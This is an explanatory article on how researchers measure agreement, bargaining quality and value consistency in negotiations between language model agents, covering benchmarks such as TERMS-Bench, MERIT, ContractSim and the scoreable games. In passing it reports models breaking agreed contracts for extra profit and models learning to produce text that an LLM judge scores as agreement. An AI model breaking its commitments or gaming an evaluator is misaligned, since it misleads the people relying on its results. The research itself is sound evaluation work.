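# Measuring consensus and stated values in negotiations between language model agents

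## What has to be measured when language model agents negotiate

In a negotiation between language model agents, two or more agents exchange messages to try to resolve a conflict between their instructions. In this literature, an agent is a language model with a role, a goal and a turn in the conversation. Researchers stage these negotiations to compare how well models bargain, to train models on disputes, or to simulate how people with different values might settle a moral question. Afterward, someone has to determine from the transcript whether the agents agreed, how good the agreement was, and whether each agent kept to the values it started with. This is difficult because the same transcript can support several answers.

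### How researchers set up an agent, and what record it leaves

An agent's persona is the identity or set of values it has to represent. The easy way to give an agent a persona is to describe it in a prompt. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality. During training, both agents ran on copies of the same model, Qwen3-14B, so they differed in little besides the prompt.

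The more resource-intensive method is fine-tuning, which means further training that changes the model itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Peking University used it in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* because, they argue, safety-trained models often cannot represent a region's values adequately from a prompt alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into eight agents, each representing a different country, using about 150,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs. The pairs came from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of human values in more than 120 societies, and the number of pairs for each answer was proportional to the share of respondents who chose it. The agents also received a prompt describing their culture. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a revised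 version of the paper, adds large-scale human studies.

Agents then take turns speaking. In experiments by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, each agent speaks once per turn and sees only the two most recent turns. This is a sensible way to save memory, but an agent that no longer sees its opening statement can drift away from it even if no other agent has persuaded it. Zhang and colleagues have each agent speak twice per round, first to describe how it currently weighs its principles and then to propose a new one.

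Each negotiation needs a rule for when it ends, and studies use different ones. In the buying and selling game of *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), the negotiation ends when a player accepts or rejects the deal. Anantaprayoon and colleagues have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the latest exchange after every turn and decide whether the two sides have agreed on a plan, with a limit of seven turns. Zhang and colleagues stop when neither side adds a new principle. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated counterpart that can walk out from the halfway point onward if the other agent's offers keep leaving it worse off than no deal.

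A rule that stops a negotiation when the agents agree is also a test of agreement, and it can record an agreement that would not have lasted. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which two agents settle on the value 17 in the first round and the majority moves to 13 in the next. A rule that stopped at the first majority would have recorded 17, so the paper's rule waits until an answer has lasted a set number of consecutive rounds. Experimenters can check whether early stopping inflates agreement by switching it off. When Shao (2026) did this in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, the share of groups reaching unanimity rose from 86% to 87% for a model in chat mode and from 96% to 100% for the same model in reasoning mode, so early stopping had not inflated agreement in that experiment.

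The record of a negotiation contains the messages, any formal offers, any votes or acceptances, and usually a final statement from one or both sides. *MASTraceBench* (2026) also logs every proposal an agent considered, then replays the negotiation with each one swapped in to learn whether the opponent would have accepted it. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, also logs which messages arrived and which agents were present at each point, since an agent that has left the group may still appear in the transcript.

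In the evaluations by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, one of the agents writes up a proposed resolution whether or not the two sides reached an agreement. Someone who read only this final statement could mistake a failed negotiation for a successful one.

For open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, researchers can also obtain the probability that the model gave to each word it wrote, or to any other text they feed it. Several of the measures for free text depend on these probabilities.

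### Negotiations with payoffs and negotiations without

In some negotiations, every possible deal has a numerical value for each party. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) includes a standard example. Two players divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs, and each has private whole-number values for the items. They alternate proposals, either may accept the other's latest offer, and each scores the value of what it receives. If the turns run out before an offer is accepted, both score zero.

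The buyer and seller game in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) is simpler still. The seller has a cost, the buyer has a maximum price, and they haggle. Suppose the cost is 40 and the maximum is 60. At a price of 55, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 5. At 45, the seller gains 5 and the buyer gains 15. At 70, the seller gains 30 and the buyer loses 10, so the buyer should have walked away. A party's walk-away value is the payoff it gets with no deal, which is zero here, and anyone who knows the payoffs can see when an agent has accepted less. The sale at 70 would still count as a success in the deal rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in an agreement.

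Other negotiations have no such numbers. In one dilemma from *Learning to Negotiate*, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent must honour patient confidentiality and the other must pursue justice for the innocent. If they agree to persuade the client to come forward, nobody has written down what that outcome is worth to the agent that stood for confidentiality, and it is not obvious that such a figure exists. The 457 questions that Zhang and colleagues put to their cultural agents, on subjects such as religion, family roles and criminal justice, also have no such figures attached.

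Researchers can construct a numerical score for a free-text negotiation. Zhang and colleagues compute a utility for each proposal from how closely its wording resembles the agent's own opening principles, how closely it resembles the other side's principles, and how far it departs from what the agent has already proposed, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. This utility steers the negotiation, but it is a formula the experimenters chose for scoring text, whereas the seller in the haggling game actually receives the price. Gao makes the more general point that open-ended decisions require a validated mapping from statements to positions before anyone can measure the distance between those positions. Most of the difficulty with free-text negotiation lies in that mapping.

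### Tokens, log-probability and perplexity

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given everything before it. It can also process a finished text and give a probability for each token in it, whoever wrote the text.

Take a text of four tokens, "We accept your offer", and suppose that the model gives them these probabilities:

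| Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| We | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| accept | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| your | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| offer | 0.10 | −2.303 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01, the probability of the whole text. Such products become too small to work with as texts get longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the sum is −4.605, the log-probability of the text.

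Longer texts nearly always have lower log-probabilities, since every extra token adds another negative number. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ).

The average log probability is −4.605 / 4 = −1.151, so the perplexity is exp(1.151), or about 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it had predicted every token with certainty. If the same four probabilities were repeated in a text of eight tokens, the probability of the whole text would fall to 0.0001, but the perplexity would stay at 3.16. Zhang and colleagues say they use perplexity because it corrects for length in this way.

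The likelihood a model assigns to a text depends on the model and on what precedes the text, including the persona, which is why it interests people who study negotiation. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) represents each party by a model prompted or fine-tuned with that party's opinion, and treats the likelihood the model gives to a statement as a sign of how well the statement suits the party. Perplexity-based acceptance, from Zhang's group, uses a related idea and checks whether the gap between two agents' perplexities on each other's answers has shrunk. Both methods assume that a party would accept a text because the text is likely under its model, but a politician can accurately predict an opponent's speech and still vote against it.

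### Four meanings of consensus

Suppose two agents advise a town on whether its library should open on Sundays. Agent A has to protect a common day of rest and must refuse any plan under which paid staff work on a Sunday. Agent B has to widen access to public services. A begins, "The library should stay shut on Sundays." B answers, "It should open all day, like any other day." A offers, "Then let volunteers open it on Sunday afternoons." B replies, "Agreed, Sunday afternoons." The experimenter then asks both for a final statement. A writes that volunteers will open the library on Sunday afternoons, and B writes that its usual staff will.

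Agent A made an offer and agent B accepted it. In a game with an "accept" button, that would settle whether they reached consensus.

However, the agents' final statements agree about the opening hours but disagree about who does the work. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for an LLM judge (a language model that labels or scores a transcript) that rules out consensus when any answer overlaps only partially with another. Under that prompt, the library talks fail to reach consensus. A laxer judge that compared only opening hours would find consensus. Numerical answers also need a threshold for agreement. Gao, whose agents estimate how many workers a site needs, counts them as agreeing when their estimates for each role are within one worker of each other.

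Whether each side could live with the result depends on whose version becomes the plan. Both could accept A's version, but B's breaks the one condition A had to insist on. Where payoffs exist, this meaning can be defined exactly. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a replication of an earlier six-party benchmark, uses two criteria. The strict one requires all six parties to reach their minimum score, while the looser one allows one party to fall short unless it is one of the two whose consent the game requires. Blair and Larson apply the idea to free text by searching for the statement that leaves its least satisfied party as satisfied as possible.

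The last meaning comes from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no party can do better by changing its own position while the others keep theirs. The compromise of volunteers on Sunday afternoons may well not be an equilibrium, even though both agents accepted it. A's firm condition concerned only paid work, so A might have accepted Sunday mornings too, in which case B would have gained by asking for them. The opening positions, "shut" and "open all day", are an equilibrium despite the flat disagreement if each agent would rather leave the question unsettled than be the only one to give way, because neither then gains by moving alone.

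Zhang and colleagues define consensus in this last way, and they say that the consensus they seek "isn't full agreement or complete convergence". Each party keeps its core principles and concedes on secondary ones, which produces two weightings, one for each side's list of principles. They add a condition meant to ensure that neither side could become both truer to itself and more acceptable to the other. The definition is reasonable, but readers who see "consensus" in a results table will probably think that the two parties want the same thing.

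### Validity, reliability and the cost of agreeing

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or when a different person applies it. It is valid if it measures the thing it is named after. Reliability is easier to check. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agreement among three annotators was 0.947 on whether agents' responses fitted their assigned stances, but only 0.541 on which facts were critical to an issue. A score based on judgments about which facts are critical will therefore vary with who makes them.

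A measure of consensus can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Shao studied 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle, the Wason card selection task, and counted how often everyone in a group ended on the same answer. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. If their last recorded selection counts as their final answer, 24.0% of the groups were unanimous. The figure is 57.0% if only people who posted are counted, and 52.0% if only submitted answers are used, over the 98 groups where that was possible. Anyone can repeat these calculations and get exactly the same results, but the results differ from one another because each definition of "everyone agreed" treats silent people differently. Shao therefore treats the definition of consensus as part of the argument for a study's validity. The same code can also measure different things in people and in agents,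 because the experiment required a final answer from every agent but not from the people.

Even a valid measure of agreement would not measure the quality of the agreement. In the shopping negotiations of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), only 0.6% to 8.2% of talks ran out of time, so the agents nearly always reached an agreement, yet the best model's overall score was 42.3, far below the maximum. The difference between agreement and quality is clearer in tasks with a correct answer. When Shao disguised the card puzzle with neutral words, groups of agents in reasoning mode agreed 98.7% of the time, and 74.0% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

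Disputes over values have no answer key, so a natural measure to report alongside agreement is what each side gave up to reach it. An agent that accepted every proposal would get the highest score on agreement alone, and models do seem inclined to agree. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) ran 362 debates between agents that had no instruction to agree, and after three rounds their final positions had an average semantic similarity of 0.880. Zhang et al. (2026), in *PoliCon*, a test of political consensus-building, found that models favoured the dominant party's stance over uniting the smaller parties. Training can also push models towards agreement. When Anantaprayoon and colleagues gave zero reward to any negotiation that ended without agreement, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97% and the average length fell from 2.3 rounds to 1.9. They warn that faster convergence may reflect premature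 compromise.

Consistency alone is no better as a measure, because an agent that only repeats its opening position keeps all its values without reaching an agreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore pair their acceptance score with value self-consistency, the share of ten value dimensions on which an agent's label is the same before and after the negotiation. This pairing is right in principle, but self-consistency should be reported separately for each agent. An average of 50% could mean that each agent changed on five of the ten dimensions, or that one changed on all ten and the other on none.

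## Scoring agreements when every party's payoff is known

Agreements are easiest to score when experimenters have given every party a payoff for every possible deal. Researchers can then calculate whether a deal was worth making, who gained from it and whether the parties overlooked a better one. They still have to choose what to compute, and the simplest measure, the deal rate, can be higher for a bad negotiator than for a good one.

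### One sale at several prices

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 100 for a bicycle and the seller will accept no less than 60. As in the earlier haggling example, both walk-away values are zero, and each party's limit is the price at which a deal is worth the same to it as no deal. The bargaining range runs from 60 to 100. Its width, 40, is the surplus, the total gain the parties have to divide. A party's surplus share is its own gain divided by the surplus.

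| Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Buyer's surplus share | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 70 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 300 |
| Sale at 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 400 |
| Sale at 105 | −5 | 45 | −12.5% | −225 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Both parties gain from a sale at 70. At 105, the buyer loses 5, but their payoffs still add up to 40, so a score based only on the total would be the same for both sales.

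A deal is Pareto efficient if no other possible deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. When the parties are settling only a price, every price is efficient, even 105, because any lower price costs the seller money. The test is more useful when they have several things to settle. Suppose fast delivery is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4. With slow delivery at 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10. With fast delivery at 76, the buyer gains 34 and the seller gains 12, so agents who agreed on the slow deal missed one that both would have preferred.

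The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the efficient deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains, among deals that leave neither worse off than walking away. It is different from the Nash equilibrium. For a bicycle sold at price p, the product is (100 − p)(p − 60), which peaks at p = 80. The sale at 70 is 10 away from the Nash solution in price. On a graph of the two parties' gains, it is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, away. The sale at 105 is 25 away in price and about 35.4 away on the graph.

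Whether an agent should aim for the Nash solution depends on whom it works for. The buyer would rather pay 70 than 80. Surplus share measures how well an agent served its own side, while distance to the Nash solution measures how evenly the parties divided the gains, so an agreement can score well on one measure and only moderately on the other.

### Why a high deal rate can hide bad bargaining

A buyer that offers 99 straight away will close nearly every sale and gain 1 each time. A buyer that holds out for 70 and closes half its sales will gain an average of 15 per attempt, but have a lower deal rate. If the limits are reversed, so that the buyer can pay at most 60 and the seller needs at least 100, any price leaves at least one of them worse off than walking away. The right result is then no deal, but the deal rate still counts any agreement as a success.

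*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two situations. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a language model haggles over one price with a program whose limit, urgency and bargaining stance are known to the evaluators. A second language model only puts the program's decisions into words. Every agent faces the same opponents in the same 1,800 negotiations, of which 1,200 have a price both sides could accept and 600 do not.

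In the 1,200 negotiations with a bargaining range, a failed negotiation counts as a surplus share of zero. The average over all attempts is then a product:

surplus share per attempt = agreement rate × surplus share per agreed deal.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share per deal | Share per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
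| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The fixed rule in the last row uses no language model. With each offer, it moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit, which is enough to tie for the highest agreement rate. Of the 13 language models, all except GPT-4o-mini agreed in at least 95.1% of the feasible cases. (The paper's text gives the lowest figure as 93.4%, which does not match its table.) The deal rate therefore barely distinguishes Claude Opus 4.6 from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, although Claude took a third more of the available surplus.

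In the 600 negotiations without a bargaining range, twelve of the thirteen models never made a deal. The other, Qwen3.6-Plus, made one, for a false agreement rate of 0.17%. Final outcomes miss some lapses, however. GLM-5.1 never closed a deal in these negotiations, but in some of them it offered prices beyond its own limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues record such offers separately as violations, which seems right because a different counterpart might have accepted them.

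An agent that does not know its counterpart's limit cannot expect to take the whole surplus, so the group also computes what an ideal strategy would earn against this program. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 76.3% of that amount and GLM-5.1 earned 76.8%.

These figures all measure what an agent won for its own side. Ranking the agents by how balanced their agreements were would give a different order. When the parties negotiate only a price, the Nash solution is the midpoint of the range, a share of 0.5. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro comes closest, with an average of 0.523, but lopsided deals in both directions could also produce an average near 0.5.

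### Profit per attempt, and a score that favours closing

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for models buying products from a seller played by DeepSeek-v3.2. ReAct prompts the buyer to reason before it acts. OG-Narrator uses a formula to raise the offer steadily from 50% to 100% of the budget, and the model writes the words around it. The paper's own method gives the buyer a prompt containing the formula for MERIT, the paper's score, as a private target.

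| Buyer and method | Deal rate | Average price of closed deals | Profit per attempt | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, ReAct | 99.6% | 278.6 | 22.5 | 1.849 |
| GPT-5.1, OG-Narrator | 50.4% | 184.7 | 25.1 | 1.423 |
| GPT-5.1, MERIT prompt | 99.1% | 270.1 | 30.7 | 2.027 |
| Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | 99.8% | 295.0 | 6.1 | 1.457 |
| Sonnet 4.5, OG-Narrator | 67.1% | 218.0 | 40.6 | 1.856 |
| Sonnet 4.5, MERIT prompt | 99.8% | 281.5 | 19.6 | 1.778 |

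Profit is the budget minus the price, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. With GPT-5.1 as the buyer, OG-Narrator closes about half as many deals as ReAct but earns slightly more overall, because it makes about 50 per deal, compared with about 23 for ReAct. The difference is much larger with Sonnet 4.5. But holding out reduced profit with DeepSeek-v3.2, where OG-Narrator closed only 12.2% of deals and made 6.3 per attempt, compared with 14.4 for ReAct.

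GPT-5.1 paid 94 less on average under OG-Narrator than under ReAct, but its profit per closed deal was only about 27 higher. Price plus profit gives the average budget for the goods it bought, about 301 under ReAct and 235 under OG-Narrator. It seems that OG-Narrator's successful deals were disproportionately for cheaper products, which would explain most of the apparent saving. The average price, like any average over closed deals alone, can be skewed by which deals close.

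The MERIT column also needs care, since GPT-5.1 scores lower under OG-Narrator than under ReAct despite the higher profit. The score for a closed deal is

MERIT = 1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049 × AR.

CS is the buyer's surplus share. NP is how far the price fell from the seller's first asking price, as a fraction of the gap between that asking price and the seller's cost. AR is how closely the item bought resembles the item the buyer wanted. When the seller offers only one item, AR is always 1, so the buyer gets 1.1049 points for closing a deal at any price, while a failed negotiation scores zero.

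In the bicycle example, if the seller first asks for 120, a purchase at 70 scores 2.60 and a purchase at 100, the buyer's limit, scores 1.40. A buyer that gets the bicycle for 70 half the time and otherwise fails to reach a deal averages 1.30. It therefore ranks below a buyer that always pays 100, even though it gains an average of 15 per attempt and the other buyer gains nothing.

Oh and colleagues recruited 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations and fitted MERIT's weights to their choices. MERIT predicted those choices better than profit alone, scoring 0.80 against 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the pairs differed in the price of the same item or in which item the buyer ended up with. This supports giving weight to getting the right item rather than a substitute. It gives much weaker support to the large bonus a buyer receives for closing at all, and the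 researchers assumed the score of zero for failure. Profit per attempt is the better guide for a buyer that mainly wants to save money.

### Passing over a better offer

Final payoffs also leave out the offers an agent turned down. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) measures this with acceptance regret. A party has acceptance regret if the other side earlier made a feasible offer worth more to that party than the contract it finally agreed to. If the seller offers the bicycle at 75, the buyer refuses, and they later settle at 80, the buyer has acceptance regret.

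In ordinary haggling this should be rare, because sellers usually lower their prices as talks go on. The negotiations in ContractSim, the paper's evaluation suite, are more complicated. A customer and a caterer write an eleven-week contract in plain language, covering five deliveries, six payments, prices for three dishes, and any extra clauses they like. A new draft can improve one term and be worse overall without either agent noticing.

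A language model first translates such a contract into prices, quantities, dates and clauses. A program then values the contract by calculating what each party can expect to earn if each keeps to it as long as the other does, given the chances of price rises, spoilage and lost deliveries. The researchers checked the translations of all the final contracts by hand and found no errors.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated 18 times in each of nine pairings, and 159 of the 162 negotiations (98.1%) ended in agreement. Only 84.9% of the contracts were worth signing for both parties, and the rest left at least one party worse off than no contract would have. Depending on the model, acceptance regret occurred in 0.0% to 27.8% of agreements for customers and in 13.7% to 31.5% for suppliers.

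Acceptance regret counts how often an agent passed over a better offer, but not how much it lost by doing so. Refusing 75 and settling at 76 counts the same as refusing 75 and settling at 99. The measure is also calculated in hindsight, so it can count refusals that were reasonable gambles at the time. The calculation uses the true probabilities of price rises and losses, which only the supplier knows, so a customer's regret may come from missing information rather than poor judgment. A supplier's regret is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake.

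Sajja and colleagues also compute the Pareto frontier, the set of contracts from which neither party can gain without the other losing. When prices and deliveries were certain, the models' contracts came fairly close to it, and some lay on it. In one highly random environment, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that were on average worth signing for both sides. A simple rule in which each side gradually lowers its demands did better than the models. All these values assume that both parties honor the contract, but when the models later had to carry out contracts, they often broke them for extra profit.

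### Six parties with secret score sheets

The scoreable games that Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2024 adapt an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties discuss a construction project with five open issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Every party has a minimum score and a secret score sheet worth up to 100 points. The leading party opens with a preset deal, the parties make proposals in random order for 24 rounds, and then the leading party proposes the final deal.

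A program checks the final proposal against the parties' score sheets, and the parties do not vote on it. In the basic game, 55 of the 720 deals pass the looser test, which lets one party without a veto fall short of its minimum. Only 12 pass the strict test, which requires every party to reach its minimum. The benchmark therefore measures whether the parties ought to accept a deal rather than whether they accepted it.

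Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the basic game with 14 models, playing 20 games with each. All 14 were older than the leading models in TERMS-Bench, and most of the larger ones ran in compressed form. GPT-4o passed the looser test in 75% of games and the strict test in 10%. A version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did best on the strict test, passing it in 65% of games. A simple program whose agents adjust the last proposal until it meets their own minimum passed the strict test in 47% of games, more often than all but two of the language models.

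The benchmark also counts how often an agent proposes a deal that falls below its own minimum, which the agent can check using only its own score sheet. GPT-4o did this in 0.58% of its proposals and Mixtral-8x7B in 23.64%. A good final result can hide such proposals. Mistral-Small passed the looser test in 80% of games, even though 11.15% of its proposals fell below its own minimum. The rate does not show whether an agent added up its points wrongly or gave in to the others.

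The replication tested three claims about the benchmark. The first, that it allows an objective comparison of models, did not hold up. On the looser test, Mistral-Small beat Qwen2.5-72B by 40% to 30% in one game and lost to it by 0% to 80% in another. GPT-4o mini's result in the basic game ranged from 5% to 65% depending on the prompt. With only 20 games per result, the standard error can be as large as 11 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little, but the larger ones are hard to explain by chance.

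The second claim was that the games are diverse and easy to adjust. They were easy to adjust, but the original prompt for creating new scenarios produced a construction project ten times out of ten.

The third claim was that models told to be greedy or hostile will behave that way and harm the group. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues count this as confirmed, though their results support the claim about behavior better than the claim about harm. Greedy agents kept higher scores for themselves. When all six parties were greedy, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate on the looser test fell from 85% to 15%. But GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 55% to 80% with one greedy party other than the leader, and to 90% with one hostile party that had no particular target.

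Leakage is how often agents reveal their secret scores. In the original study, an LLM judge read each conversation and decided whether this had happened. The replication's most useful finding was that most of the leakage in its own runs came from a bug. When a model left out the tags that marked its public answer, the program also showed the model's private notes to the other parties. After the group changed how the program handled such answers, measured leakage fell from 69.42% to zero for Llama-3-8B and from 44.62% to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The earlier figures mostly reflected formatting errors by these weak models rather than a tendency to reveal secrets.

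The new leakage check searches public answers for the labels of private sections, so it would miss an agent that mentioned its scores in an ordinary sentence, although the group says it also verified outcomes by hand. The group also argues that agents had been using the leaked information to reach deals. Success rates on the looser test fell after the fix for four of the six affected models, which fits that explanation, but rose for the other two.

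Two other faults in the original scoring code made results look better than they were, even though the payoffs were known exactly. The code lowered the leading party's minimum by 10 points, and if that party's final proposal was unreadable, it scored an earlier one instead.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues add three overall scores for a deal: the sum of the parties' points, the lowest party's points, and the product of all the points, which they call Nash social welfare. This product resembles the one in the Nash bargaining solution but does not subtract each party's minimum acceptable score. For example, if two parties have minimums of 50 and 20, a deal worth 45 and 60 has a product of 2,700, and a deal worth 55 and 40 has a product of 2,200. The first deal scores higher even though the first party should refuse it. If the minimums are subtracted first, only the second deal gives both parties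 a gain.

### Where the payoffs run out

Each of these measures requires the payoff a party would get without a deal, which is unknown in the dispute over Sunday library opening. An experimenter could decide that leaving the question unsettled is worth 5 to agent A, which has to protect a common day of rest, and that a compromise letting volunteers open the library is worth 6. A then gains 1 from the compromise. If the experimenter had written 4 instead of 6, A should have rejected it. The transcript would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which number is right.

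Some values also can't be traded. Agent A, for example, has to refuse any plan that involves paid Sunday work. If A only loses points for paid Sunday work, a large enough benefit elsewhere would make up for the loss, which A's instruction rules out. The experimenter could instead forbid those plans outright, which would show whether A kept its condition but not how much A gave up in the rest of the compromise.

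Surveys offer a partial solution. Oh and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how much a buyer cares about price and about getting the right item. They could pool the answers because people broadly agree on what a camera buyer wants. In a dispute about rest days or patient confidentiality, people disagree about how much each consideration should matter, so a single set of weights would favor one side of the argument the agents are supposed to have.

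## Deciding from the text whether the agents agreed

When evaluators can't score an outcome numerically, they ask the simpler question of whether the agents accepted the same thing. They can ask the agents or another model, compare the agents' texts, or let the conversation continue and see whether the answer stays the same.

### Asking each party to accept a text

An explicit vote shows whether the parties agreed by having each one accept or reject a proposal. It works best when everyone votes on the same written text. *From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) used such a vote with people rather than agents. Thirty students at the Hellenic Open University held 75 online sessions in pairs, on questions such as whether patients with healthy lifestyles should get priority in health care. A language model read the two opinions and wrote a proposal, which each student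 accepted or rejected. After a rejection, the model collected the reasons, picked one of five strategies, such as proposing a compromise or clearing up a misunderstanding, and wrote a new proposal. Some discussions took four or five rounds.

The students had only one text to consider, so there is no doubt about what they accepted. The word "agreed" in a conversation is weaker evidence. In the library talks, agent B replied "Agreed, Sunday afternoons" and later wrote that the usual staff would do the work. If the experimenter had asked both agents to accept the sentence "Volunteers will open the library on Sunday afternoons", B would have had to commit to volunteers or object.

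Counting acceptances without a fixed text fails when both agents give way at once. *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 agents were given random starting numbers between 0 and 100 and asked to settle on a common one. When the prompts made both agents suggestible, each could adopt the other's number, so the two kept swapping and never agreed. If they had been negotiating written plans, each would have accepted the other's plan, and a program that counted acceptances would have wrongly recorded an agreement. Comparing the agents' positions catches this mistake, but that is much easier with numbers than with paragraphs.

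Even a vote on a fixed text records only that a party said yes. An agent may accept because its prompt tells it to reach a consensus, or because it has forgotten the condition it had to protect. Repeating the agent's original instructions when it votes should make forgetting less likely, but it doesn't stop the agent from accepting just because it was told to reach a consensus.

### Asking a language model to judge

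When the agents don't vote, researchers can use an LLM to judge whether they agreed. Anantaprayoon and colleagues do this after every turn. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the dilemma and the latest message from each agent, and returns YES or NO with a brief explanation. To get a YES, both agents must explicitly consent to the same actionable plan. The judge must answer NO if the agents are still debating, have postponed the decision or have agreed only on vague principles, or if one has given in unwillingly. Details can remain open in a YES if the agents have settled the main direction.

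These criteria are sensible, but the judge's input lacks some of the information needed to apply them. It leaves out the agents' personas, so the judge cannot identify which details matter. For example, who staffs the library on Sundays seems minor without the information that agent A must refuse paid Sunday work. The input also leaves out everything before the latest exchange, so an agent that gave in reluctantly two turns ago and is now politely working out the arrangements looks like a willing partner.

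In the paper's sample dialogue on the therapist's dilemma, the agent for justice suggests guiding the client towards confessing to the authorities, and the agent for confidentiality supports this. The justice agent then proposes a plan that also includes "anonymous reporting mechanisms" and asks whether to finalize it. The dialogue ends there, well short of the seven-turn limit, so the judge must have returned YES before the confidentiality agent could answer. The confidentiality agent might well have accepted, since it had suggested anonymous reporting in its own first message. But the trained model's published resolution of the same dilemma leaves out anonymous reporting, and nothing in the transcript shows that the agents decided to drop it.

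The verdict has more influence in training than in evaluation, because it decides whether a negotiation earns anything. For each dilemma, the model holds eight negotiations. If the judge returns YES, GPT-4o-mini scores the final resolution from 0 to 5 for how well it serves Collective Agency, the paper's goal of expanding everyone's capacity to act. If the agents run out of turns without a YES, the reward is 0. Each negotiation then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the messages in it:

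advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

Suppose seven negotiations score 4 and the eighth scores 0 because the judge never answers YES. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.32, so the seven each get an advantage of 0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65. If the judge was wrong about the eighth, training strongly discourages a dialogue that had succeeded. If the judge instead wrongly answers YES for a failed negotiation, that negotiation could score 4 like the others. All eight advantages would then be zero, and the failure would have no effect on training. In the actual training run, the judge marked about 3% of negotiations as failures, and their average advantage was −1.69.

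A model trained this way learns to write text that GPT-4o-mini classifies as agreement. The agents may in fact be agreeing, but the rise in the agreement rate during training can't show this, because the rate only counts GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Even the pair of personas with the lowest agreement rate, one insisting on a perfectly orderly plan and the other on an element of randomness or chaos, got a YES 82.5% of the time. Someone would have to read a sample of those dialogues to learn whether the agents reconciled the two aims or GPT-4o-mini applied a loose standard.

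Anantaprayoon and colleagues report no comparison of these verdicts with human labels. They checked the 0-to-5 scores by having a stronger model, GPT-5.2, rescore 100 dialogues. The two models gave the same score in 28% of cases. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17, while two runs of GPT-5.2 agreed with each other at 0.93. All 100 dialogues had already been judged agreements, so this check could not have detected a wrong YES.

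Consulting the judge after every turn also creates a bias toward finding agreement, because the negotiation stops at the first YES. Suppose a judge wrongly returns YES on 5% of exchanges between agents that have not agreed. Over seven turns, the chance of at least one wrong YES is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since a judge that reads one exchange correctly is more likely to read the next one correctly, so the true figure would be lower. A wrong NO matters less, because the judge is usually consulted again on the next turn.

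*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* offers some evidence on how closely automatic labels match human ones. Annotators labeled 200 failed group discussions using a list of failure types that includes premature consensus, where the group settles on an answer too early. The study's automatic labels, largely produced by GPT models, had an F1 score of 0.91 against the final human labels for broad categories and 0.84 for specific ones. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that the system found, and a perfect score is 1. These results are encouraging, but they cover all failure types together, so they do not give an error rate for consensus problems alone. Detecting premature consensus is also a different task from detecting whether a group agreed.

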